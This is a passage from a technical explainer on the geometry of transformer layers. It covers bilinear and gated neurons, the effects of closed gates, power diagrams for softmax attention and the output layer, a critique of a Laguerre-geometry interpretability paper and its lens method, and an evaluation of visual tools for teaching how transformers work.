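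Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model on simple children's stories. They took the input and output directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many rarely active features. One output feature became active on negations such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words like "good". It had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, which correspond to the two folds of a product. A feature for negative sentiment activated both terms about equally, so they cancelled, but together with a negation it strongly activated the positive term. The two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's true activation when it was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example.

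A broader test on three models with up to 335 million parameters found that most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with their best two-term approximation, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. However, these correlations depend on the autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

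Bilinear models performed only slightly worse in these tests. After the same number of passes over the stories, the loss was 1.337 for a bilinear model, 1.332 with ReLU gates and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After equal training time, the three losses were within 0.001 of each other. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to a bilinear model by gradually making its SiLU linear over 120 million tokens, then training for another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 above a control's, and the gap was still shrinking.

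Later work has applied the same mathematics to activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) breaks activations into polynomial features and reads the features' shapes from the weights. It finds that shapes needing more than one direction are common in language models. Separately trained autoencoders differed in their individual components but recovered a stable subspace. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) contrasts bilinear MLPs with TensorLens, which writes an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operator. That operator changes with the input, so the description is still nonlinear.

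Some SwiGLU layers in trained models already behave like bilinear ones, as Sun and colleagues found in the layers of Llama 2 7B that create massive activations. For the affected tokens, SiLU left the gate values almost unchanged. In the quadratic form for each coordinate that became massive, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, so the output was approximately λ(s·x)² for a single direction s. The massive coordinates shared nearly the same s, which explains why they appear together and in fixed proportions.

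After RMSNorm, (s·x)² equals d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. This model has d = 4,096, so the value is 4,096 for a perfectly aligned token and about 1 for a random one. The first token of a text tends to be aligned with s because it can attend only to itself, so early attention acts on it as a fixed linear map that turns it towards s. Gates aren't necessary for such large activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GELU layers, and its activations reached 3,369, compared with 3,818 with SwiGLU.

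### What trained gated neurons read and write

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified every MLP neuron in 12 models by the angles between its weight vectors. They counted two directions as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and as opposed if it was below −0.5. The classes depend only on the absolute value of the gate's cosine, because reversing both the input and output directions leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The table gives the counts for OLMo-7B, combining the paper's "typical" and "atypical" variants.

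| Class | Output and input directions | Output and gate directions | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | unrelated | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned or opposed | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | opposed | aligned or opposed | 847 | 0.2% |
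| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposed | 260 | 0.1% |

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.5, so these alignments come from training. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, including 50% of those in layers 7 to 11. The median cosine between input and output directions was positive in the early-middle layers of all 12 models and negative in the last layers. In GPT-2, which has no gates, earlier work found neurons with opposing input and output directions mostly in early layers.

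Conditional enrichment is a form of stretching. Suppose an idealised neuron has w = κu, where u has length 1, and s is the normalisation scale. The neuron multiplies the part of the residual stream along u by 1 + κ·SiLU(g·x)/s. If κ/s is 0.5, a gate reading g·x of 3 multiplies it by 2.43 and a gate reading of −1 multiplies it by 0.87. The next normalisation then acts on a stretched vector, as in Conjecture's account, but here the amount of stretching depends on each token's gate reading. Real neurons fit this description less closely because the cosine between u and w is rarely close to 1, so they tend to add something that is only related to what they read.

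Gate and input directions are usually close to perpendicular, yet both can detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking". A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both directions responds positively throughout a half-plane, while one that uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) responds strongly and positively only in one quadrant. In OLMo-7B, both directions of one such neuron detect "well", and the neuron promotes "well" after "Oh".

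Another neuron shows why the weak quadrants matter. Judging by its weights, it removes "again" from the model's prediction. But when "again" is only weakly present, the gate reading is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's activation, and the neuron reinforces the word instead. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, therefore distinguishes the four sign combinations.

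These examples come from the last layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them because they were easy to interpret. A gate direction can also have more than one meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate vector of one Gemma neuron into several parts, which respond to time expressions, negation and code for graphical interfaces.

### The leak through closed gates

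In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) added up the small responses of closed gates across a layer. In ten gated models, 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons had output directions pointing at least slightly along their input directions. Such a neuron adds to what it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a little when its gate is closed. On average over directions, the next MLP layer cancelled 15% to 46% of what an earlier layer had written, though it amplified a fifth to a third of directions.

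This gives another explanation for why neighbouring blocks tend to undo each other's changes, described earlier under norm blindness. Patrawala and colleagues suggested that one block adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLP layer shrank the previous layer's contribution at a different token at least as much as the one at its own token. The correction is therefore a general contraction, at least at the level of whole directions.

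One experiment tested whether the negative side of SiLU causes the negative cosine between neighbouring contributions, by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting that side to zero. The average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while in a control it stayed at −0.170. The loss ended 0.165 higher than the control's. However, small models with 51 million parameters, trained from the start without the negative side, did as well as ordinary ones (3.439 against 3.441). A trained model may therefore depend on the negative side even if it could have learned to work without it.

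*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative readings of one group of neurons sharply lowered scores on grammar tests, with less effect on other tasks. The average contraction therefore doesn't account for everything closed gates do.

### A gate that closes again

SiLU keeps growing for large positive readings. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced it with MemGLU, a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero:

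c₀ · tanh(a) / cosh(a)

Here c₀ is a constant that matches the typical size of SiLU's output at the start of training. The function peaks at a = 0.88 and falls to 0.10·c₀ at a = 3, where SiLU gives 2.86. MemGLU folds the positive half of the gate axis over itself, so a = 0.69 and a = 1.10 both give 0.48·c₀.

The comparison of MemGLU with SwiGLU used models of 9 and 30 million parameters, with three random seeds at each size. For each seed, both gates used the same initial weights and data order. At 9 million parameters, MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's (5.720 against 5.727), and it was lower in all three pairs. At 30 million, it was 0.12% higher (3.558 against 3.554), and higher in all three pairs. The smaller models were barely trained, since a loss of 5.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 300.

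The trained SwiGLU models nevertheless relied on the open tail. Only 5% of the larger model's gate readings were above 0.88, but these produced 55% of the summed squares of the neurons' responses. In the MemGLU model, the corresponding figures were 4% and 9%. Ge and colleagues then changed the SwiGLU gate above 0.88 without retraining and measured the increase in loss.

| Change to the gate above 0.88 | 9M model | 30M model |
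|---|---|---|
| Hold it at the value it has there | +0.032 | +0.122 |
| Make it decay smoothly | +0.093 | +0.303 |
| Set it to zero | +0.403 | +0.960 |

Holding the gate constant keeps these neurons active and removes only the extra size, so it does much less damage than silencing them. All three changes did more damage in the larger model, so the dependence might keep growing as models get larger.

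MemGLU also differs from SiLU for negative readings. It is an odd function, so readings of −0.88 and +0.88 give outputs of equal size and opposite sign. For small readings it is almost linear, which makes the neuron nearly bilinear. The experiment therefore compares gates that differ in more than their tails. It still shows that small language models can learn about equally well with a gate that neither stays open for large positive readings nor closes quickly for negative ones. MemGLU ran about 10% slower at 30 million parameters, though Ge and colleagues had not optimised its code.

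### Normalisation in front of a gate

RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, with its gain folded into the weights, so the gate reading g·x can't exceed √d·|g| in size and the input reading u·x can't exceed √d·|u|. If g and u are perpendicular unit vectors, the pair of readings lies in a disc of radius √d. For d = 4,096 the radius is 64, but a random x usually lands within two or three units of the centre. The bilinear response (g·x)(u·x) reaches its maximum of d/2 = 2,048 when x points halfway between g and u.

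The same normalisation makes a gated neuron more sensitive than a ReLU neuron to the rest of the vector. As in the example of the confidence neurons, adding a perpendicular component as long as the rest of the residual stream raises the normalisation scale by 41%. If the neuron reads none of that component, both of its readings fall by 29%. A ReLU neuron without a bias also responds 29% less, but a bilinear neuron's response halves because it multiplies the two readings. For a SwiGLU neuron with readings of 3 and 2, the response drops from 5.72 to 2.68. A percentage error in a frozen scale therefore roughly doubles when it passes through an open gate.

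Folding also describes gated layers well, and a gate's folds don't weaken in high dimensions as those of normalisation do. Projecting the input onto a gate direction of length 1 gives values of typical size 1 at any d, and squaring them folds the data at full depth without a shift. In a layer without biases, the crease always passes through the origin, but a component that all tokens share acts like a bias and moves the crease relative to the data.

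Normalisation, however, gives the whole layer the same input for every point on a ray. A bilinear neuron responds identically to points on a hyperbola, but other neurons may still separate them, and the residual stream keeps the original vector.

The exact list of folds also covers only one bilinear layer at a time. With a frozen scale, one layer is quadratic in the residual stream, but two in a row produce terms of degree four, which a matrix of pairwise interactions can't represent. SwiGLU has no exact list even for one layer, so the eigenvectors describe it well only where its gates are wide open, as in the layers that create massive activations.

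## What geometry do softmax attention and the output layer have?

Softmax is smooth, but the regions where each score is the largest can have flat sides. If the scores are linear functions of a vector, as in the unembedding or in an attention head with fixed keys, the space of vectors divides into flat-sided cells, one for each token or key that can have the largest score. These cells form exactly a power diagram. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* tries to extend the cells to whole models, but several of its arguments for the extension fail. The paper also proposes a method for reading hidden vectors, which outperforms two older methods in its tests but doesn't depend on the theory.

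### Score differences and weighted averages

Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the softmax probabilities. The scores 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) because the common factor e¹⁰ cancels. Softmax therefore does not depend on the score vector's component along the all-ones direction, just as LayerNorm does not depend on that component of a residual-stream vector. Unlike LayerNorm, softmax does depend on the size of what remains. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so two tokens are equally likely on the hyperplane where their scores are equal.

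A model's logits lie in a low-dimensional subspace. GPT-2 Small, for example, computes 50,257 logits from 768 numbers, so its subspace has 768 dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that the final normalisation further confines the logits to an ellipsoid within that subspace. Someone who receives only a model's log-probabilities can subtract their mean, which recovers the logits up to the constant that softmax ignores, and check whether the result lies on a known ellipsoid. In tests with OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, each output was closer to its own model's ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final OLMo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

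In attention, the softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors (the vectors it copies from each position). The output therefore lies inside the convex hull of the values and can't be longer than the longest of them. With two positions, it lies on the segment between v₁ and v₂, and the weight on v₁ is

1 / (1 + e^(−q·(k₁ − k₂)/√d_k))

where q is the query, k₁ and k₂ are the keys, and d_k is their number of coordinates, 64 in GPT-2 Small. As the query moves along k₁ − k₂, the output slides from one value to the other along an S-shaped curve, much like the curve that normalisation produces. Moving the query in any perpendicular direction has no effect. A single head can't leave the hull, but a layer adds up several heads, and the sum can lie outside each head's hull.

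### The power diagram of the unembedding

A power diagram has a set of centres c_j, each with a weight ν_j. A point z belongs to the centre for which

‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j

is smallest. This quantity is the power distance. If all the weights are equal, each point belongs to its nearest centre, and the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Raising one weight enlarges that centre's cell. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) brought power diagrams to neural networks and notes that adding the same number to every weight leaves the cells unchanged.

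Ma and Wolfinger apply the idea to the unembedding, where token j has a row W_j and possibly a bias b_j. They choose the centre W_j/2 and the weight b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. The power distance is then

‖z − W_j/2‖² − b_j − ‖W_j‖²/4 = ‖z‖² − (W_j·z + b_j)

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest power distance is the one with the largest logit.

If two tokens have rows (2, 0) and (0, 4) and no biases, their centres are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their weights are 1 and 4.

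| Point z | Logits | Power distances | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | −1 and 1 | first |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 4 | 0 and −2 | second |
| (2, 1) | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | tie |

The point (1, 1) is closer to the first centre, at distance 1, than to the second, at distance 1.41, but the second token has the higher probability because its weight is larger. The boundary between the two tokens is the line y = x/2. If the weights were equal, it would be the parallel line y = x/2 + 0.75.

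Most current models leave out the unembedding bias, so every boundary passes through the origin. Each cell is then a cone with flat sides, and the top token depends only on the direction of z.

The diagram describes the vector after the final normalisation. Folding the normalisation into the unembedding, as before, carries the diagram back to the residual stream h. In the notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), row W_t becomes u_t = P(γ ⊙ W_t), and the token's logit is u_t·h/σ(h) + W_t·β. With RMSNorm, P and β drop out and σ(h) divides every logit equally, so the top token is the one with the largest u_t·h. The residual stream therefore has an exact power diagram with centres u_t/2. With LayerNorm, the term W_t·β acts like a neuron's bias and can bend the boundaries into cones, as a bias does for ReLU neurons.

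### Empty cells

Two tokens with different rows each have a cell, but with three or more tokens, some can have none. Without biases, a token can never have a higher logit than every other token if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows.

Geometry alone doesn't rule out empty cells when the vocabulary is far larger than d, so Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for them in 150 public models. For each token, a fast search starts at the token's row and repeatedly reflects the point across the boundary with whichever token is winning there. If the token hasn't won after a set number of steps, a linear program determines whether it can win at any point. The seven language models had no empty cells. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly for rare and noisy tokens.

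A bias in the output layer can create cells of finite size, which a vector can enter only if it has the right length. The final normalisation fixes that length, apart from the effects of its gain and bias, so some cells may contain no vector that the normalisation can produce.

### Attention with fixed keys

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, derive the same kind of diagram for an attention head. With the keys fixed, they use the keys themselves as centres and ‖k_j‖² as weights, so the power distance is

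‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j

The key with the largest dot product with the query gets the largest attention weight. Keys at (2, 0) and (0, 4) divide the queries along the line y = x/2, just as the two tokens did. The centres and weights are different, but the boundary is the same because doubling every score doesn't change which one is largest.

Brody and colleagues' "unselectable" keys are those with empty cells. In the earlier example, a query at the position of the unselectable key (1, 0) has a power distance of −1 from that key but −5 from the key (3, 1). Su and Liu point out that keys of equal length have equal weights, which turns the diagram into an ordinary Voronoi diagram. This is why rescaling the keys to one length made them all selectable. In a transformer, however, the head's key matrix acts after normalisation, so the keys generally have different lengths.

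The cells also don't show how much weight the top-scoring key receives. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the cells are the same at every temperature (the number that divides the scores before softmax). For example, if there are 1,000 keys and the top one scores 2 higher than each of the others after the division by √d_k, it receives only 1/(1 + 999·e⁻²), or 0.7%, of the attention, and the output is close to a plain average of the other values.

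Su and Liu show that the attention output lies within D(N − 1)e^(−δ) of the winning key's value, where N is the number of keys, δ is the winning key's lead over the runner-up in scaled score, and D is the largest distance from the winning value to any other. For 1,000 keys, this guarantees an error below 1% of D only if δ is at least 11.5. Power diagrams therefore describe heads that concentrate on one token much better than heads that spread their attention.

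This also depends on the keys staying fixed. When the vector at the current position changes, both its query and its key change, so the position's score against itself is quadratic in the vector, as in a bilinear layer. If the whole text can vary, all the boundaries are generally curved.

Su and Liu also count regions, using a simplified transformer with ReLU neurons, no normalisation, and attention at zero temperature, where each head attends only to its highest-scoring key. With H heads and N tokens, each combination of selected keys can define a region, so one layer has at most N^H regions. Over L layers, with H below d, the maximum grows with text length as N^(HL). Because of the simplifications, this count has the same problems as other region counts and some additional ones.

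### Concepts as cells

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as the cell of one token, and a category such as "animal" as the union of its members' cells. They argue that concepts are linearly separable because a flat boundary lies between any two cells. Every linear classifier has such boundaries, including one with random weights, so they can't explain anything that a language model learned.

Whether a flat boundary also separates two whole categories depends on the model. Ma and Wolfinger give a linear program that would answer this exactly, but test it indirectly by training linear classifiers (probes) to tell animal words from plant words and event words from cognition words. The words come from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They compare three ways of representing a word: its unembedding row after whitening (a rescaling that evens out the variance), a final hidden vector, and its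 cell.

To turn a cell into a vector, they use its "lifted" point. In the standard construction this is the centre with one extra coordinate, ‖c_j‖² − ν_j. Substituting their own formulas gives

‖W_j‖²/4 − (b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4) = −b_j

In a model without unembedding biases, the extra coordinate is always zero, so the classifier receives only the plain row at half its length. Any advantage over the whitened row then comes from leaving out the whitening, not from the weights of the diagram. The table gives percentage error rates averaged over 500 random splits.

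| Model | Words | Whitened row | Final hidden vector | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | animal, plant | 12.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Phi-2 | event, cognition | 21.3 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | animal, plant | 8.7 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | event, cognition | 21.8 | 22.6 | 20.6 |
| Pythia-70M | animal, plant | 16.7 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| Pythia-70M | event, cognition | 24.1 | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-3-270M | animal, plant | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
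| Gemma-3-270M | event, cognition | 23.7 | 24.2 | 19.8 |

With shuffled categories, all three methods had error rates between 48% and 50%, so the separation between the categories is real. Cells did best on all four event–cognition tests but only one of the four animal–plant tests. The gaps between methods were often smaller than the variation between splits, which was 2 to 7 percentage points.

### The domination score

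Ma and Wolfinger also want to recover hierarchies, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. For tokens A and B they define

Domination(A → B) = ν_A − ν_B − ‖c_A − c_B‖²

and state a theorem that if this score is positive, B's cell lies inside A's. The theorem is false. Inserting the centres and weights gives

Domination(A → B) = b_A − b_B + ½(W_A − W_B)·W_B

which is A's logit minus B's logit at the point W_B/2. A positive score therefore shows only that B's centre lies on A's side of the boundary.

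For example, let the rows of A and B be (4, 0) and (2, 0), without biases. The score is 2, so the theorem implies that B's cell lies inside A's. But B wins on the whole left half of the plane. At (−1, 0), the logits are −4 for A and −2 for B. Between any two tokens with different rows, each wins on a half-space, so neither token's cell can contain the other's. The proof compares A with B at B's centre, where B's power distance is lowest, and assumes that A wins everywhere else. But A's power distance also changes from point to point.

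Another weakness of the domination score is that it can change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. But adding (−3, 0) to both rows in the example gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the score falls from 2 to −1.

The score could still work as a rule of thumb, because training settles on particular rows. For "Dogs" in Phi-2, the score placed "puppy", "furry" and "barking" below and "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals" above. Distance alone couldn't separate the two groups. But "furry" and "barking" are not kinds of dog, so the score seems to reflect association as well as inclusion.

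In a larger test, Ma and Wolfinger compared a category name's score for each member of the category with the name's average score for random background tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the random baseline in brackets.

| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73.3 (50.6) | 88.4 (51.6) | 72.4 (51.6) | 58.7 (51.1) |
| Pythia-70M | 92.5 (54.0) | 90.2 (53.8) | 55.8 (54.4) | 45.2 (53.8) |
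| Gemma-2-2B | 56.7 (57.9) | 61.2 (57.7) | 74.8 (57.0) | 65.0 (57.8) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96.1 (48.0) | 95.1 (45.9) | 98.2 (47.0) | 95.4 (45.9) |

The score is well above its baseline in most cases, but it falls below the baseline for cognition words in Pythia-70M and animals in Gemma-2-2B, and barely exceeds it for events in Pythia-70M. An earlier method based on attributes such as "can fly" scored close to chance. This is weak evidence against the earlier method, because its attribute data weren't public and Ma and Wolfinger used principal components instead.

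Even the high scores may be due to row length. Without biases, the score equals half of (W_A·W_B − ‖W_B‖²), so for a given dot product it is higher when B's row is shorter. If ordinary words have shorter rows than the random tokens in the background set, they would score higher whatever the relation between the words. Comparing animals with other ordinary words of similar row length would test this.

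### From the output layer to a whole model

To extend the cells to earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger start with a model that receives a single token. Each attention head then gives that token a weight of 1, so the attention layer adds a fixed linear function of the vector. If the MLP layers use ReLU and there is no normalisation, the map from any layer to the logits is piecewise linear. Every hidden vector lies in some linear region and ends up in the cell of some token, which serves as the region's label. Each token's cell splits into more and more regions in earlier layers, like a tree with the token at its root. For smooth activation functions, Ma and Wolfinger substitute the ReLU approximation described earlier.

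When the input has several tokens, attention to the other positions adds a displacement Δ to the vector at each layer. This can move the vector into a region with a different label, and it then continues through the same fixed network. This account describes a transformer as a fixed map plus jumps caused by context.

The displacement Δ contains more than context, though. If a head gives the current position an attention weight of π, its part of Δ is the contribution of the other positions minus (1 − π) times the current position's own contribution. If π is 10%, Δ subtracts the 90% of the own-token contribution that the fixed network includes but the real model never added. The fixed network matches the model exactly only for the first token of a text.

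Ma and Wolfinger remark that RMSNorm rescales each vector along its ray but preserves its assignment to regions. This conflicts with the cone result for neurons with a bias, since rescaling can move a vector across a flat boundary that misses the origin.

Without biases, scaling up the input doesn't change a single layer's on/off pattern, but it can still change which token has the highest logit. Suppose two tokens have the output rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an MLP layer adds (0, 2) to the vector (1, 0). The sum is (1, 2), so the second token has the higher logit. For the vector (3, 0), a ReLU layer without biases or normalisation would add (0, 6), and the second token would still have the higher logit. With RMSNorm in front, the layer adds (0, 2) as before, so the sum is (3, 2) and the first token has the higher logit.

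In normalised models, every hidden vector still has a label, which is the top token after running the remaining layers. But the regions with a given label no longer have flat sides, and the map inside them isn't affine.

### The logit lens and the Geometric Lens

Researchers had a way to read hidden vectors as tokens before this theory. The logit lens, which an online post introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual vector at an earlier layer. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, it is

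LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

where W_U is the unembedding. This amounts to setting every later layer's update to zero. Geometrically, it finds the cell of the output diagram that contains h, as if h had already reached the last layer.

Applying GPT-2's output layer to the vectors at successive layers gives predictions that become steadily more like the final one. This worked less well in other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average predictions of most layers differed from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. They explain the mismatch between layers partly by the later updates, which don't average to zero, so leaving them out shifts the vector. Layers also use different directions for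 the same information, so the output diagram may not fit an earlier layer.

The tuned lens trains an affine map for each layer that brings the vector closer to the form the unembedding normally receives. It had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested. An affine map followed by linear scores gives linear scores, so in an RMSNorm model the tuned lens also divides each layer into a power diagram, with different centres from the logit lens's.

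The Geometric Lens of Ma and Wolfinger runs the model's later layers without context. From the chosen layer onwards, every head gives the current position a weight of 1 and all other positions a weight of 0, and the lens reports the top token at the end. It needs no training. It uses the model's own GELU or SwiGLU layers and normalisation, so it would work the same way if the theory of linear regions were false, and good results with it therefore don't support the theory.

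Ma and Wolfinger argue that the lens gives the true meaning of a hidden vector, because a trained model has only one division into regions. However, the division depends on which parts of the model one switches off. The labels would change if one removed all later attention, kept each head's actual weight on the current position, or removed all later layers, as the logit lens does. Forcing all heads to attend to their own position also gives later layers inputs they rarely receive, which is similar to Belrose and colleagues' objection to the logit lens.

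### Recovering facts at layer 20

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens showed a pattern in Phi-2 that the other methods did not. Between layers 20 and 25 of 32, the top token was "Paris" without its leading space, and in later layers it was "Paris" with the space. Ma and Wolfinger suggest that the model computes the fact before the exact form of the token.

Ma and Wolfinger then used the method on misleading prompts. One prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then has the model name the city that contains the Louvre. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. Ma and Wolfinger compared their method with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden vector into a separate prompt and reads the model's next token. The test used 100 facts about each of Paris, London and Berlin, and scored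 the token that each method found at layer 20. The table gives the average accuracy over the three cities, with the model's ordinary answer as the baseline.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

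The Geometric Lens did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and city and tied with Patchscopes in the other. Its accuracy ranged from 6% (London in Gemma-2-9B) to 61% (London in Gemma-2-2B), so it usually failed to recover the fact.

The choice of layer makes the comparison less informative. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 after looking at the Geometric Lens's output in Phi-2, but that layer is about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B and only halfway through Gemma-2-9B. The logit lens and Patchscopes might do better at other layers. The comparison also leaves out the tuned lens because it needs training.

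The gain has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve regions. If the residual vector already holds information about the Louvre by layer 20, and later heads copy "Lyon" from the prompt, then switching off the context removes the copying and leaves the fact. Blocking only the later attention to the two city names would test this. It would also help to test the lens when the context is right and the model's memory is wrong, since a method that always ignores later context would give the wrong answer there.

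### A two-dimensional map of the cells

Ma and Wolfinger also draw the cells, using a small network that they call the Laguerre Autoencoder. An encoder maps each final hidden vector to a point in the plane, and a decoder maps the point back to d dimensions. Training minimises

φ₁ ‖h − D(E(h))‖² + φ₂ · CrossEntropy(unembedding of D(E(h)), top token of h)

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction, and the second asks the reconstruction to stay in the same cell. They set φ₁ to 1 and φ₂ to 20. To place a vector from an earlier layer on the map, they first carry it to the last layer with the Geometric Lens. A prompt then appears as a path through coloured regions, one region per token. For the Louvre prompt, the path passes through the "Paris" region before it ends in "Lyon".

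The regions on the map correspond to real cells, but the map distorts their shapes. The decoder turns the plane into a curved sheet in d-dimensional space, and the map shows which cells the sheet crosses. A flat slice through a power diagram would show convex polygons, whereas the sheet can bend around cells, cross one twice or miss it altogether. Areas and distances on the map therefore mean little, and a path that crosses many regions may be short in the model's d-dimensional space.

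Ma and Wolfinger also note that the path for a prompt's first token collapses to a single point, and take this as confirmation that all its hidden vectors share a cell. But the path would collapse in any model, because the first token has no context to switch off. The lens therefore finishes the model's own computation from whichever layer it starts at, and reaches the same final vector each time.

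## What do visual and interactive tools teach, and when do they mislead?

A picture reliably shows what a nonlinear step does when it includes everything the step acts on, as a two-dimensional drawing of normalisation does. Pictures of real models leave out almost all the dimensions, and the choice of what to leave out can create or hide patterns. One randomised study found that an interactive viewer taught beginners more than a blog post or a video, but the study's quiz had no questions about normalisation. Other research found that data scientists often trust charts they can't read correctly.

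### Four kinds of tool

In Conjecture's LayerNorm notebook, the user drags a slider to stretch or shift a circle of points. Next to the circle, a curve plots each point's old horizontal coordinate against its new one. Both drawings are exact because the example has only two dimensions. By moving the slider, a user can find that the circle starts to fold when the shift passes 1. But the picture always has two dimensions, and at 768 dimensions the fold nearly disappears. The text around a slider can also be wrong. A commenter noticed that the notebook gave the length of a standardised vector with n coordinates as 1/√n instead of √n.

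Step-by-step viewers follow a text through a whole model. LLM Visualization, a website by Brendan Bycroft, draws a transformer in three dimensions and shows its arithmetic, but doesn't accept the user's own text. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does. It runs GPT-2 Small in the browser and draws the tokens as bands flowing through the model. Users can pick a block and an attention head, and change the settings for choosing the next token. In one example, raising the temperature lowers the top token's probability from 73% to 22%. By April 2026, more than 490,000 people had used the tool.

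Transformer Explainer covers softmax in detail but shows LayerNorm and the activation functions only as dots with short pop-up notes. Cho and colleagues made this choice after machine learning instructors warned that the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes and draws the exact boundaries of a network's linear regions, along with its exact decision boundary, over a part of the input space that the user chooses. A video on the project page shows the regions shifting as a small classifier learns to separate two circles of points. Earlier methods estimated the decision boundary by sampling points, according to *Exact Visualization of Deep Neural Network Geometry and Decision Boundary*, a workshop paper on the same method. SplineCam requires the network to be piecewise linear, so it can't draw a standard transformer exactly.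 On a flat slice through a high-dimensional space, it shows only the regions that the slice crosses, and real data may lie far from the slice.

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features found in language models, and graphs of how those features influence each other on a given prompt. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used it to share graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. GLUScope is a similar tool for gated neurons. Browsing may not reveal how features differ. In the model they studied, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not make the differences clear. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on texts built for the purpose.

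### What users learn

The 2026 version of Cho and colleagues' paper includes a randomised study of people who wanted to learn about text-generating AI but knew little about it. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes with one of three resources: Transformer Explainer, an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or a 3Blue1Brown video series. They then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions. The analysis covered 90 people, 30 in each group. Those who used Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons).

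People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the tool, but they scored lower on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can make people feel they understand something without helping them remember it. One viewer who had rated their understanding 4 out of 5 said they couldn't remember the details once the quiz began.

The study has several weaknesses. The tool's developers ran it and used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the tool. They excluded 38 of the 128 participants for inattention or for failing questions about their study material. These exclusions came after participants had studied different materials, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. Participants took the quiz immediately after studying, so it doesn't measure what they remembered later.

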